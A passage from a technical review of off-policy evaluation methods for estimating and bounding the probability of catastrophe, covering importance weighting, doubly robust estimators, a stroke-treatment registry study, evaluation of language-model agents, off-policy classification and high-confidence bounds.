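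Regression also averages small groups of records with others. Suppose one state accounts for 200 of the log's 100,000 decisions, and a risky choice there causes a catastrophe half the time. The log would contain about ten such choices and five catastrophes. A model that averages over groups of at least 50 records, a common precaution against overfitting, would combine those ten choices with at least 40 ordinary ones and estimate their risk of catastrophe at 11% or less. That estimate is correct on average for the log, but it makes a policy that enters the dangerous state more often than the logging policy did look safer than it is.

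The model has no data to smooth for actions the logging policy never took. The sum in the target includes every action the learned policy might take, but no record corrects the prediction for an untried one. In a table that starts at zero, the entry for an untried action stays at zero, so the action appears perfectly safe. A neural network extrapolates a number from other states and actions. Later rounds carry that number back into the estimates for earlier decisions.

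### Weighting states instead of trajectories

Another way to avoid long products of ratios is to ask how often each policy reaches a given situation by any route. Let d_π(s, a) be the average number of times per episode that the learned policy takes action a in state s, and d_b(s, a) the same number for the logging policy. The *state-distribution ratio* and the resulting estimate are

ω(s, a) = d_π(s, a) / d_b(s, a)

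p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ ω(sᵢₜ, aᵢₜ) · cᵢₜ

where cᵢₜ is 1 if decision t of episode i caused a catastrophe. In the running example, ω is just under 4 for every risky choice, whatever came before it. All 50 catastrophes therefore get the same weight, and the estimate is again 1.98% with a standard error of 0.28 points. Like the plug-in estimate, it goes wrong if the recorded state leaves out something that affects the danger, such as whether the episode already contains a risky choice.

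The evaluator can't calculate ω from the two policies alone, because ω also depends on how the environment moves from state to state. Most methods use a balance condition, which requires the number of times a policy visits a state to equal the number of episodes that start there plus the number of arrivals from other states. Many earlier methods search for ratios that satisfy this condition and use a second set of functions, called critics, to detect violations, so they can miss any violation the critics can't detect.

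van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, fit the ratios without critics. Their method starts with a guess and weights the recorded transitions accordingly. It then works out which states and actions would come next if the learned policy were choosing, mixes these with the starting states, and fits new ratios to the result. They prove that with unlimited data each round shrinks the error by at least a fixed factor, provided the model can represent the true ratios. Unlike the usual guarantees for FQE, theirs doesn't require the model to represent every intermediate step. The main results apply to discounted outcomes, in which later events count for less.

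They also offer a version for logs with incomplete coverage, which stops counting rewards at the first state and action the log doesn't cover. If rewards are never negative, this gives a cautious lower bound on the policy's value. But a lower bound on the probability of a catastrophe is optimistic. If the learned policy takes an untried action in 5% of its episodes, and the estimated chance of a catastrophe before that point is 1.9%, the true probability (ignoring discounting) could be as high as 6.9%.

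Like trajectory weights, state ratios give an estimate of zero for a danger missing from the log. When a dangerous state has few records, the fitted ratio depends heavily on what the model learned from neighbouring states, so the smoothing problem applies here too.

### Doubly robust estimation

A value model's bias is hard to measure from the log, as Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation*, observe. The *doubly robust* estimator, which statisticians first developed for incomplete data, starts with the model's estimate and uses importance weights to correct its errors:

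p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ { V̂(sᵢ₁) + Σₜ wᵢ,₁:ₜ · [cᵢₜ + V̂(sᵢ,ₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sᵢₜ, aᵢₜ)] }

Q̂ is the model's estimate of how dangerous an action is, and V̂ is the average of Q̂ over the actions the learned policy would take. V̂ is zero once the episode ends. Both depend on the number of decisions left, which the formula omits for brevity. The bracket compares what happened at a decision with what the model predicted.

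The estimator is unbiased if either the weights or the value model is correct, assuming the evaluator fits the model on separate episodes. If the weights are correct and coverage holds, the model's predictions cancel on average, however bad they are, so the estimator has the same average as per-decision importance sampling. If the model is correct, each bracketed term averages zero, so errors in the weights add no bias.

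This protection does little to reduce the variance when catastrophes are rare. Suppose the evaluator in the running example had a perfect value model. The model alone would give the true value, 1.98%, exactly. Adding the correction leaves the average unchanged but raises the standard error to 0.87 points, almost the same as the 0.88 points for importance weighting without a model. Nearly all the noise comes from which risky choices happen to end in disaster, and the model can't predict that, even though it correctly gives each one a 1% chance.

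Farajtabar and colleagues propose fitting the value model to minimise the variance of the final estimate. This can help considerably in other problems, but here no value model could bring the standard error below 0.87 points.

The correction also comes from a very small part of the log. With the perfect model, the 60% of episodes that contain no risky choice contribute nothing to it. If the model instead predicts no danger anywhere, only the 50 or so episodes that ended in catastrophe contribute. If the log contains no catastrophes, the doubly robust estimate is zero, because FQE predicts no danger anywhere and every bracket is zero.

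Replacing the trajectory weights with state-distribution ratios brings the standard error in the running example back to about 0.28 points. Van der Laan and Kallus show that the error of this combination depends on the product of the errors in the ratios and in the value model, so small errors in both have little effect on the estimate. Near a rare state, though, both errors may be large, because the ratios and the value model are fitted to the same few records.

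### The stroke registry study

A precise estimate can still mislead if it depends on the wrong features of the reward. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* describes policies for choosing drugs to prevent clots after a stroke, using the records of 44,894 patients treated in South Korea from 2018 onwards. The policies chose among six treatments during acute care and again at discharge. The outcome was a disability score three months later, from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

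Importance weighting could not give a reliable estimate, because the effective sample size was only 94 patients. At the registry's in-hospital death rate of 1.7%, a group that size would include about two deaths. The study therefore relied on FQE. It also compared the FQE estimates with the values that the training algorithm had assigned to its own policies. Across about 450 training runs, the algorithm's values were 5 to 131 times as large. Training tends to inflate these values because it favours actions whose estimates are too high. FQE avoids this particular source of bias because it fits a new value function to a fixed policy.

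The standard reward was minus one sixth of the disability score, with an extra penalty of 0.3 for death and a bonus of 0.1 for little or no disability. By this measure, the learned policy did slightly better than the doctors' treatment. The apparent improvement was larger when the reward also penalized deterioration within the first 72 hours.

The study then tested whether the reward was mostly measuring how ill patients had been on arrival. A separate model predicted each patient's disability score from 743 characteristics, not including treatment, and explained about 70% of the variation. The study subtracted this prediction from the actual score, so that the new reward was for doing better than expected. It adjusted the early-deterioration penalty the same way.

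| Reward | Estimated improvement over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| Standard, with early-deterioration penalty | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Prognosis removed from disability score, no penalty | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 |
| Prognosis removed from disability score but not from penalty | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Prognosis removed from both | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |
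| Disability after one year | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 |
| Disability after one year, prognosis removed | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 |

The study calls the problem "reward-embedded confounding". Sicker patients receive different treatment and have worse outcomes, so a value model can attribute the effect of a patient's prognosis to the treatment. The estimated benefits were also all small. One point on the disability scale, the smallest difference the study treats as clinically important, equals 0.167 in these units, so even +0.0101 is only about 6% of that difference.

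These results are good evidence that the original improvement was fragile, but they don't measure how much of it came from confounding. A prognosis fixed before treatment doesn't depend on the policy, so in an exact evaluation, subtracting it would leave the difference between the two policies' values unchanged. Any change in that difference must come from errors in the value model or from something else that changed along with the reward.

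The policies being compared also differed, because the study trained a new one for each reward. The effective sample size rose from 0.21% of the patients to 2.5% when the study removed prognosis. The corrected three-month reward also dropped the extra penalty for death and the bonus for a good recovery. The one-year comparison is cleaner because neither version of the reward included those terms. In that comparison, the improvement disappeared completely.

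The study estimates that the correction could also absorb up to 27% of a true effect. Adjusting for a 27% loss would raise the estimated benefit from +0.0033 to about +0.0045. The correction can only remove the part of a patient's prognosis that the registry recorded, so confounding by unrecorded factors may remain.

Neither of the study's standard checks settles the matter. The E-value measures how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to explain a result away. The study reported a high E-value, about 18, for the +0.0101 estimate, but calculated it from the estimate divided by its standard error, so a larger dataset would raise it even if the benefit stayed the same. The other check compared FQE with a doubly robust estimate. With the standard reward, they differed by 0.055, eight times the apparent improvement. With prognosis removed from the disability score, they differed by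 0.007, which the study counted as agreement even though it was twice the estimated improvement.

All these figures also average disability and death together, so they could hide an increase in deaths. The study left out about 4,900 patients with no three-month score, whose strokes had been more severe on average.

### Language models and agents

When the policy is a language model, an action can be an entire response. The response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the short pieces of text the model produces one at a time. Small differences between two models' token probabilities therefore multiply, as they do over the decisions of a long episode.

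*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared five language-model policies on 4,961 prompts, using GPT-5's grades as the reference. Stabilising the importance weights made them more even and raised the effective sample size from below 1% of the log to more than 80%, but the weighted estimates still put only 47% of pairs of policies in the right order, slightly worse than guessing. The log still contained too few responses of the kind the new models typically wrote. For policies that differed meaningfully from the logging policy, only 19% to 49% of logged responses fell in the range that covered 90% of the new policy's responses.

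The most accurate approach was to have each new policy write fresh responses and have a cheaper language model grade them, after calibrating its grades against a small reference set. This ordered 94.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 94.1% for a doubly robust version that also used the log. Fresh responses are an option here because writing an answer that nobody acts on is usually harmless, though grading the answers costs more than writing them.

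Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, also use fresh responses, but correct the automatic grades with human judgements of an older model's responses. Ordinary doubly robust weights would make this correction almost useless. If the average weight in the log is 0.1 instead of 1, and the grader's error is never more than 0.3, the correction can change the estimate by at most 0.03. Xiang and colleagues instead estimate

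V̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ ĝ(z̃ⱼ) + Σᵢ wᵢ · [g(zᵢ) − ĝ(zᵢ)]

where ĝ is the automatic grade, g the human grade, z̃ⱼ the new model's N responses and zᵢ the older model's. The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and come from optimal transport, a method for matching two collections at the lowest total cost. The cost here is the distance between responses in an embedding, a numerical representation of their meaning. In its simplest form, the matching assigns each new response to the most similar human-graded one and assumes that the grader makes the same error on both. The version they ran spreads each assignment over several similar responses.

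They tested this on two collections of human preferences, estimating how often people preferred a model's response to a rival's. The average error was 4.9 percentage points for GPT-4 and 1.0 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with 8.8 and 6.5 for the doubly robust estimator. In the main tests, the errors ranged from about 1 to 10 points. Estimates with errors of this size are useful for win rates near one half, but much too imprecise for a catastrophe probability of 2%.

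Xiang and colleagues did not test their method on rare or severe harms, and there are reasons to expect it to handle them poorly. Their theory assumes that the grader's errors change smoothly with meaning, but instructions to delete a backup and not to delete it may have similar embeddings and very different consequences. Their main tests also used at most a couple of thousand human-graded responses. If the older model caused a particular harm once in 10,000 responses, that sample would probably contain no examples of it, so the correction could not account for the grader missing it. The method covers only single responses, not agents that take a series of actions.

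Letting an agent act can be dangerous even during evaluation, because it may send a message or delete a file. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluates the agent in a simulation learned from the log. At each step, the agent reads a compressed version of the current observation and chooses an action. A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, then produces the next observation. Other parts of the system predict the reward and whether the episode has ended. The estimate is an average over 32 or 64 simulated episodes.

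Liu and colleagues tested this on text-based tasks: question answering, science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. They made progressively worse versions of each agent by replacing more of its actions with random ones, from none to all, and checked whether the simulation ranked the versions correctly. The average rank correlation with real performance was +0.82, where +1 is a perfect ranking. Weighted importance sampling averaged +0.48 and FQE +0.10. FQE was at a disadvantage because they had to run it as if the agent took the highest-valued action rather than the one it would really choose. The doubly robust estimator produced values as large as 6 × 10²⁰ for a score between 0 and 1.

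The simulation was much worse at estimating the level of performance than at ranking. These are the results for one of the household agents:

| Share of random actions | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success rate | 25% | 14% | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| Estimated success rate | 79% | 79% | 79% | 77% | 78% |

The rank correlation for this agent was +0.80, but it comes from differences of one or two percentage points between the estimates, and in single runs it ranged from −0.50 to +1.00. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a good ranking doesn't imply accurate values. They also found no consistent relationship between how well the simulation predicted held-out records and how well it evaluated agents, so an evaluator can't use prediction error to tell when to trust the simulation.

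The method may also hide unusual dangers because it steers the simulated observations towards futures in which the agent's own choices would be likely. Contrary to what Liu and colleagues state, their formula doesn't generally reproduce the agent's true trajectories even with a perfect model of the log, because it multiplies the log's probabilities by the agent's without dividing by the logging policy's. For a single decision in the running example, this would give the risky action a share of 1.3% instead of 20%. The simulated agent still chooses its own actions, so its risky choices don't disappear in this way. But the steering makes the environment's response to an action depend on what the agent is likely to do next, which doesn't happen in a real environment. The steering evidently helps with ordinary performance, since removing it made the rankings worse on two of the three tasks where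 Liu and colleagues tried this.

Liu and colleagues did not test rare severe outcomes either. Their rewards measured task success, and they ran each version of an agent only 64 to 128 times in the real environment. A catastrophe with a probability of 2% would have happened about one to three times in each set of runs, too few to check the simulation's estimate of that probability.

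## Scoring a policy by whether it avoids catastrophic actions

The simulated environments of Liu and colleagues often ranked agents correctly but gave badly wrong estimates of their success rates. A ranking may be enough if the evaluator only has to choose between policies. In *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019) proposed a score designed for ranking, so that they could choose among many robot-control models without trying each one on a real robot. Their method, *off-policy classification*, checks whether a policy's value function can separate actions that leave success possible from actions that guarantee failure. It needs neither the logging policy's probabilities nor a model of the environment.

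### Feasible and catastrophic actions

The method applies to tasks in which every episode ends in success (a reward of 1) or failure (0), with no reward before the end. An action in a given state is *feasible* if some policy could still succeed after it, and *catastrophic* if none could. A state is catastrophic if every action in it is catastrophic. "Catastrophic" therefore means that failure has become unavoidable, as in a medical dead-end, even if the failure is minor, such as a robot failing to grasp an object.

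A policy can fail by choosing a catastrophic action, or by choosing a feasible one and having bad luck. Suppose an episode has T decisions. Let εₜ be the chance that the policy chooses a catastrophic action at decision t, given that success is still possible at that point, and let ε be the average of εₜ over the T decisions. Let c be the largest chance that any feasible action leads to a catastrophic state. Irpan and colleagues prove that

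probability of success ≥ 1 − T(ε + c)

Every failure has a first decision at which success becomes impossible. The probability that this happens at decision t is at most εₜ + c times the probability of reaching t with success still possible. Since the latter probability is at most 1, the product is at most εₜ + c. Summing over all T decisions gives a failure probability of at most T(ε + c). For example, a policy with a 1% chance of a catastrophic choice at each of ten decisions, in an environment with no bad luck, succeeds at least 90% of the time.

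### Filling in the missing labels

To estimate ε, the evaluator needs to know which logged actions were catastrophic. Every action in a successful episode must have been feasible, because otherwise the episode could not have succeeded. A failed episode doesn't show which action, if any, was catastrophic, so the evaluator can label many actions as feasible but none as catastrophic.

*Positive-unlabelled learning* is a set of techniques for this situation, in which some examples have a positive label and the rest are an unlabelled mixture. Let p be the share of all actions that are feasible. The average of any quantity f over all actions is then a weighted average of its values for the two kinds, and rearranging gives

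(1 − p) · E[f | catastrophic] = E[f] − p · E[f | feasible]

The right-hand side can be computed without identifying any catastrophic actions. Suppose 70% of actions are feasible, and a value function gives a high value to 60% of all actions and 80% of feasible ones. Then 0.60 − 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.04, so 4% of all actions are catastrophic but get a high value. The calculation assumes that the labelled actions are typical of feasible actions, which may be false if the successful episodes were the easy ones. The overall average must also include the labelled actions. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) shows that leaving them out biases the estimate.

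Irpan and colleagues apply this to a value function Q(s, a) whose policy always takes the action with the highest value. Their two scores are estimates of the error with the sign reversed, so higher is better:

OPC = p · P(Q > b | successful episode) − P(Q > b)

SoftOPC = p · E[Q | successful episode] − E[Q]

The first, or hard, score counts how many logged actions have values above a threshold b. The evaluator chooses b separately for each value function to maximize the score. The soft score uses the average values directly and gives each episode equal weight, whatever its length.

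The value of p can't be determined from the log, and Irpan and colleagues set it to 1 even for logs full of failures. They argue that the bound measures ε only along paths where every earlier action was feasible, and that these paths resemble those of an expert who never makes a fatal mistake and so takes only feasible actions. Setting p to 1 also prevents every policy from getting a hard score of zero, which can happen when p is below the log's success rate because the best threshold may then be one that no action exceeds. In a small test problem, the ranking improved steadily as p rose to 1, whether nearly all outcomes were failures or nearly all were successes.

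### A worked example

Suppose a log contains four episodes of two actions each, and a value function rates the actions as follows.

| Outcome | Value of first action | Value of second action |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Success | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Failure | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Failure | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The average value is 0.75 in the successful episodes and 0.525 over the whole log, so the soft score is 0.75 − 0.525 = 0.225. All four actions from successful episodes, and five of the eight actions overall, have values above a threshold of 0.4, so the hard score at that threshold is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. No other threshold gives a higher score.

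The first action of the third episode, which has a value of 0.7, lowers both scores even though it may have been a good action followed by a mistake. Doubling every value would not change the policy's choices or the hard score, but it would double the soft score to 0.45. Irpan and colleagues found that the soft score ranked policies less well when their value functions had very different scales.

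With p = 1, the soft score equals the share of episodes that failed, multiplied by the average value in successful episodes minus the average value in failed ones. Here that is 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.30) = 0.225. If the log contains no failures, every policy scores zero.

The scores also can't be converted back into an error rate. A hard score of 0.375 corresponds to an estimated error of −0.375, which is impossible for a probability. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (2017) describes negative estimates as a problem that arises when a very flexible model fits its training data too closely. In off-policy classification, setting p to 1 produces a negative estimate for any value function that separates successes from failures.

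An evaluator should implement the hard score from its formula because the published pseudocode has a sign error. The pseudocode adds each action's contribution instead of subtracting it, so a value function scores higher for placing successes below failures. The published results have the right sign, so they presumably came from different code.

### How well the scores ranked policies

Irpan and colleagues tested the scores on tasks where they could also run the policies. The simplest was a binary tree six levels deep, in which each action goes left or right and only one final position is a success. The log held 1,000 episodes of random choices, and the policies came from 1,000 randomly generated value functions. The second task was the video game Pong, cut off after the first point. They scored 175 versions of trained players on 1,140 logged episodes and measured the true performance of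 each in 3,000 episodes.

The main task was grasping objects using camera images. In simulation, 452 policies were trained on 100,000 episodes and 391 on 900,000, and each policy was then run 700 times with familiar objects and 700 times with new ones. The real-robot comparison covered 15 models, seven of which had trained only in simulation. The log contained 4,000 real grasping episodes, 40% of them successful. Each model made 714 real attempts, with success rates from 17% to 91%.

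The table gives rank correlations with true performance, including those for two baselines that also need only a value function. Temporal-difference error measures how far each value is from the reward plus the next value, so a useful correlation would be strongly negative. The sum of advantages compares the values of the logged actions with those of the policy's preferred actions.

| Task | Hard score | Soft score | Temporal-difference error | Sum of advantages |
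|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary tree | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Pong | 0.72 | 0.75 | −0.18 | −0.32 |
| Simulated grasping, familiar objects | 0.86 | 0.76 | −0.37 | 0.81 |
| Simulated grasping, new objects | 0.66 | 0.77 | −0.51 | 0.78 |
| Real grasping | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

On the real robots, a larger temporal-difference error correlated with *better* performance. The sum of advantages did well in simulation, but its correlation with performance changed sign between Pong and grasping, so an evaluator could not have known in advance whether a higher or lower sum indicated a better policy.

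The soft score's impressive 0.94 reflects more than the gap between two groups of models. Models trained partly on real grasps all outperformed those trained only in simulation, so a score could do fairly well just by separating the groups. Within each group, the published scores and success rates still give rank correlations of about 0.86 for the seven simulation-only models and 0.93 for the eight others. Both groups are small.

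The scores also worked with a simulated log in which only 1% of grasps succeeded, where the soft score's rank correlation was 0.94. With catastrophes, the imbalance is usually the opposite, and nearly every episode succeeds. The simulated log also came from a policy that acted at random 90% of the time, so it covered a far wider range of states than a log from a cautious policy would.

### Random dynamics

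The results were much worse when chance affected what happened after each action. In one version of the tree, the environment sometimes replaced the policy's choice with a random one, and in one version of Pong, it sometimes repeated the previous action.

| Task | Hard score | Soft score |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, no randomness | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Tree, 40% of choices replaced | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Tree, 60% replaced | 0.08 | 0.18 |
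| Tree, 80% replaced | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Pong, 10% repeated | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Pong, 25% repeated | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Irpan and colleagues explain that a value function has less control over the outcome in a more random environment. The definitions also stop working. Suppose the only success lies to the right, so going left guarantees failure in the original tree. If the environment can replace "left" with "right", going left still leaves some chance of success, so it becomes feasible. No action is then catastrophic from any position where success is still possible, and ε is zero for every policy.

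*Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, 2019), a blog post announcing the method, listed deterministic dynamics as an assumption and noisier tasks as future work. NeurIPS accepted the paper, and the conference's summary of the reviews (NeurIPS, 2019) praised its novelty but gave the restrictive setting as the main concern.

### Catastrophes in the running example

The running example has the same problem as the noisy tree. A risky choice is safe 99% of the time, so it counts as feasible. No action counts as catastrophic, so ε is zero for every policy, and c is 0.01. The guaranteed chance of a safe episode is therefore 1 − 10 × (0 + 0.01) = 90%, whatever the policy does.

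| Policy | True chance of a safe episode | Guaranteed chance |
|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 100% | 90% |
| Logging policy | 99.5% | 90% |
| Learned policy | 98.0% | 90% |
| Always risky | 90.4% | 90% |

The bound is correct, and almost exact for the policy that always takes the risk, but it can't distinguish between the policies. With 100 decisions per episode, it would guarantee nothing. The evaluator would also have to know c, the worst luck that can follow any feasible action, and the scores don't estimate it.

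A stricter definition doesn't solve this. If the evaluator calls an action unacceptable when its chance of causing a catastrophe exceeds, say, 0.5%, a successful episode no longer shows that its actions were acceptable. About 4,950 of the 5,000 risky choices in the log did no harm, and nearly all of them belong to safe episodes, so an evaluator who labels actions by how their episodes ended would label them acceptable.

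The scores can still vary when the bound doesn't, but here a higher score doesn't mean a safer policy. Suppose the evaluator knows each policy's exact value function, meaning the true chance of a safe ending after each action. The average value is higher in safe episodes than in catastrophic ones, by 0.0072 for the learned policy and 0.0039 for the logging policy. The learned policy therefore gets the better soft score, although it is four times as dangerous. Catastrophic episodes end early, so they contain mostly early decisions, when more of the episode's risk is still to come. A dangerous policy has lower values at those decisions, which widens the gap between its safe and catastrophic averages.

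The hard score does not depend on the size of the gap, so it is the same for both policies. Strictly, the method evaluates only policies that always take the highest-valued action, and neither of these does. A policy that did would always be cautious under either value function, so the soft score should have been tied as well.

Off-policy classification is better suited to failures that follow from a definite mistake. For example, an AI agent that deletes the only copy of a database makes success impossible with a single action. The method is poorly suited to driving or medicine, where a dangerous action usually turns out well.

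### Errors on the log and errors by the policy

Even in a deterministic environment, the scores measure something slightly different from ε. The bound concerns mistakes in the states the learned policy would reach, while the scores use the states and actions in the log. Irpan and colleagues chose not to correct for this difference with importance weights, because they assumed that the logging policy was unknown and that their own policies were deterministic. They assumed instead that error on the log is a good enough substitute, which they called "admittedly a strong assumption".

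The substitution can miss catastrophic actions because both scores use the value function only at logged actions. Suppose two value functions agree on every action in the log, but one gives a higher value than any of these to an action that nobody has tried and that always causes a crash. The two receive identical scores, although a policy that picks the highest-valued action would crash if it used the second function. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, likewise lists off-policy classification among methods that can help select a policy but can't validate behaviour the log doesn't support.

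*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) addresses the same labelling problem by using positive-unlabelled learning to infer which states are unsafe. It treats states in expert demonstrations as safe and states reached by another policy as unlabelled. It too assumes that every state is either safe or unsafe, so it cannot represent an action with a 1% risk.

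*Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) uses episodes that either succeed or run out of time to estimate how close a robot is to finishing a task. If an unfinished episode passes through a state that also occurs in a successful one, the method raises the estimates for that state and the states leading to it. This makes sense for a robot that might have succeeded with more time. Doing the same for crashes would be risky, because a car that crashes has usually passed through many of the same states as cars that didn't.

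### Ranking policies and estimating rates

Ranking policies seems easier than estimating their values. In *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that accurate estimates are sufficient but not necessary for ranking policies correctly. They trained a model to rank new policies on 30 policies whose true order they already knew. When catastrophes are rare, finding the true order would require running dangerous policies many times.

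In the worst case, ranking policies is no easier than estimating their values. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) proves that selecting a good policy needs at least as much data as evaluating one. This is plausible, since anyone who could reliably compare a policy with others of known value could find its value by repeated comparison. The good rankings on the grasping task therefore depended on features of that task, and an evaluator can't assume that rankings will be as good on other tasks.

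In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) tested the soft score on other tasks, including simulated robot arms and humanoids. They trained 256 policies per task and ran each for 100 episodes to find its true value. Many of the tasks had no natural division into success and failure, so they tried several cut-offs and used the one that worked best for the soft score. Even so, the average estimated value at the start of an episode, a simpler measure, ranked the policies better. It worked best with estimates from FQE, because training had inflated the policies' own estimates, as in the stroke study. In the humanoid tasks, the inflated estimates made the worst training algorithm look like the best.

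Starting values can also be read directly as expected returns, whereas a soft score of 0.15 can't be interpreted by itself. To turn scores into success rates, an evaluator would have to run some of the policies and fit a line. For the 15 real grasping models, the errors around the best straight line have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. That error is small enough to tell a model with a 40% success rate from one with 80%, but it is more than three times the learned policy's catastrophe probability in the running example.

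More recent work on robots tries to estimate success rates directly. *RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) combined FQE with a pretrained image model. On three real block-stacking tasks, its estimates had an average relative error of 7.5%, compared with 10% to 25% for three simulators learned from video. The simulator with the largest error, 24.5%, still had a correlation of 0.68 with true performance.

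A small error in a success rate can also be a large error in a failure rate. Deng and colleagues tested one policy on chains of five simulated tasks:

| | True failure rate | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| First task | 4% | 5% |
| All five tasks in a row | 24% | 46% |

The estimate for the first task is off by one percentage point, which is about 1% of the success rate but a quarter of the failure rate. For the full chain, the estimated failure rate is nearly double the true one. Deng and colleagues attribute the growing error to the log having fewer examples of the situations that arise late in a chain.

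Irpan and colleagues also sketched, but did not test, an extension to outcomes of different severity. It would treat each level of return as a separate success-or-failure task, score the policy on each, and add up the scores. But the underlying formula requires the probability of reaching each level, and the scores aren't probabilities.

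## Bounding the probability and severity of catastrophe

None of the estimates described so far can justify deploying a policy. In the running example, reweighting whole episodes underestimates the probability of catastrophe more than half the time, and the estimate would be zero if the log contained no catastrophes. Someone deciding whether to deploy the policy needs an upper bound that the true probability is unlikely to exceed.

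A method for calculating a one-sided 95% upper bound on the probability of catastrophe must give a number at or above the true probability for at least 95% of the logs the logging policy could produce. The chance that the bound is too low is therefore at most 5%, usually written δ. This is separate from the policy's own risk, so a full statement includes both a probability and a confidence level, such as "a catastrophe probability of at most 2%, with 95% confidence". The evaluator doesn't need a lower bound, because there is no harm in the policy being safer than expected.

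### Bounds from simple counts

When trials are independent and equally dangerous, a count is enough. After k catastrophes in n trials, the *exact binomial bound* is the highest catastrophe rate at which k or fewer catastrophes would still have a 5% chance of happening. If k is zero, this rate p satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If all 10,000 episodes in the running example's log had been safe, the logging policy's catastrophe probability would be at most 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

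For the learned policy, the evaluator can count risky choices instead. If none of the 5,000 risky choices had ended in catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe per risky choice would be at most 0.06%. The learned policy has a 20% chance of making the risky choice at each of its ten decisions, so its catastrophe probability would be at most 1 − (1 − 0.20 × 0.0006)¹⁰ ≈ 0.12%.

| Catastrophes in 5,000 risky choices | Estimate for the learned policy | 95% upper bound |
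|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.12% |
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.19% |
| 5 | 0.20% | 0.42% |
| 50 | 1.98% | 2.5% |

These bounds assume that every risky choice is equally dangerous. If later risky choices in an episode might be more dangerous than the first, the evaluator has to bound the two kinds separately. The log contains about 4,000 first risky choices and 1,000 later ones, with no catastrophes, but more than half of the learned policy's risky choices would be later ones. When the evaluator bounds each kind at 97.5% confidence, so that both bounds hold together with 95% confidence, the learned policy's bound rises from 0.12% to 0.49%.

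### High-confidence off-policy evaluation

An evaluator who can't assume that any choices are alike has to return to whole episodes and their importance weights. *Hoeffding's inequality* bounds the average of independent quantities that lie between 0 and b:

true average ≤ observed average + b · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

An episode with ten risky choices has a weight of 4¹⁰, so b is about a million. With 10,000 episodes, the second term is about 12,800, which is useless for bounding a probability because a probability is at most 1. Reducing the term to one percentage point would take about 16 quadrillion episodes.

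Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, looked for a lower bound on a policy's average return that didn't depend on b. They started from the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the observed variance and divides b by n rather than by √n. Before applying it, they cut every weighted return down to a limit c. If X̄ and V are the average and variance of the cut values, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

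true average ≥ X̄ − √(2V · ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Cutting the large values can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the average after cutting is also a lower bound on the true average. Lowering c shrinks the last term but discards more of the return. The formula is valid only if the evaluator fixes c in advance, so Thomas and colleagues chose c using a twentieth of the log and calculated the bound from the rest.

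They compared the bounds on 100,000 trajectories from a simulated car that has to climb a hill. The weighted returns averaged 0.191, and the largest they observed was about 316, although values above a billion were possible.

| Method | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson (uses the largest observed value) | 0.055 |
| Cut values, then empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |

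Thomas and colleagues also tested the method on a rare outcome, clicks on advertisements, using a simulator fitted to a large company's website. Users clicked about 0.38% of the time under the old policy and 0.43% under the new one. The method needed 2 million trajectories to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. They note that the website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect that many trajectories in days or weeks. A hospital could not collect 2 million patient trajectories that quickly.

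### Limiting harm from above

The same bound doesn't work for harm because cutting large values, like the clipping described earlier, makes catastrophes look rarer. An upper bound on the average of the cut values can therefore fall below the true probability of catastrophe.

Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, solve this by subtracting the largest possible outcome before weighting and adding it back afterwards. For a catastrophe, which counts as 0 or 1, this amounts to

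P(catastrophe) = 1 − E_b[w · (1 − Y)]

The average on the right is the probability of a safe episode, so the 2015 method's lower bound on it gives an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

The bound is valid but, like the earlier estimate from clipped safe episodes, much higher than the true figure. In the running example, the best limit is about 20, and the resulting upper bound is typically about 19%. Almost 10 percentage points of that come from the weight that the method cuts off, and nearly 8 more from uncertainty about the rest. The bound hardly depends on how many catastrophes the log contains:

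| Method | Bound with 50 catastrophes | Bound with none |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial, all risky choices alike | 2.5% | 0.12% |
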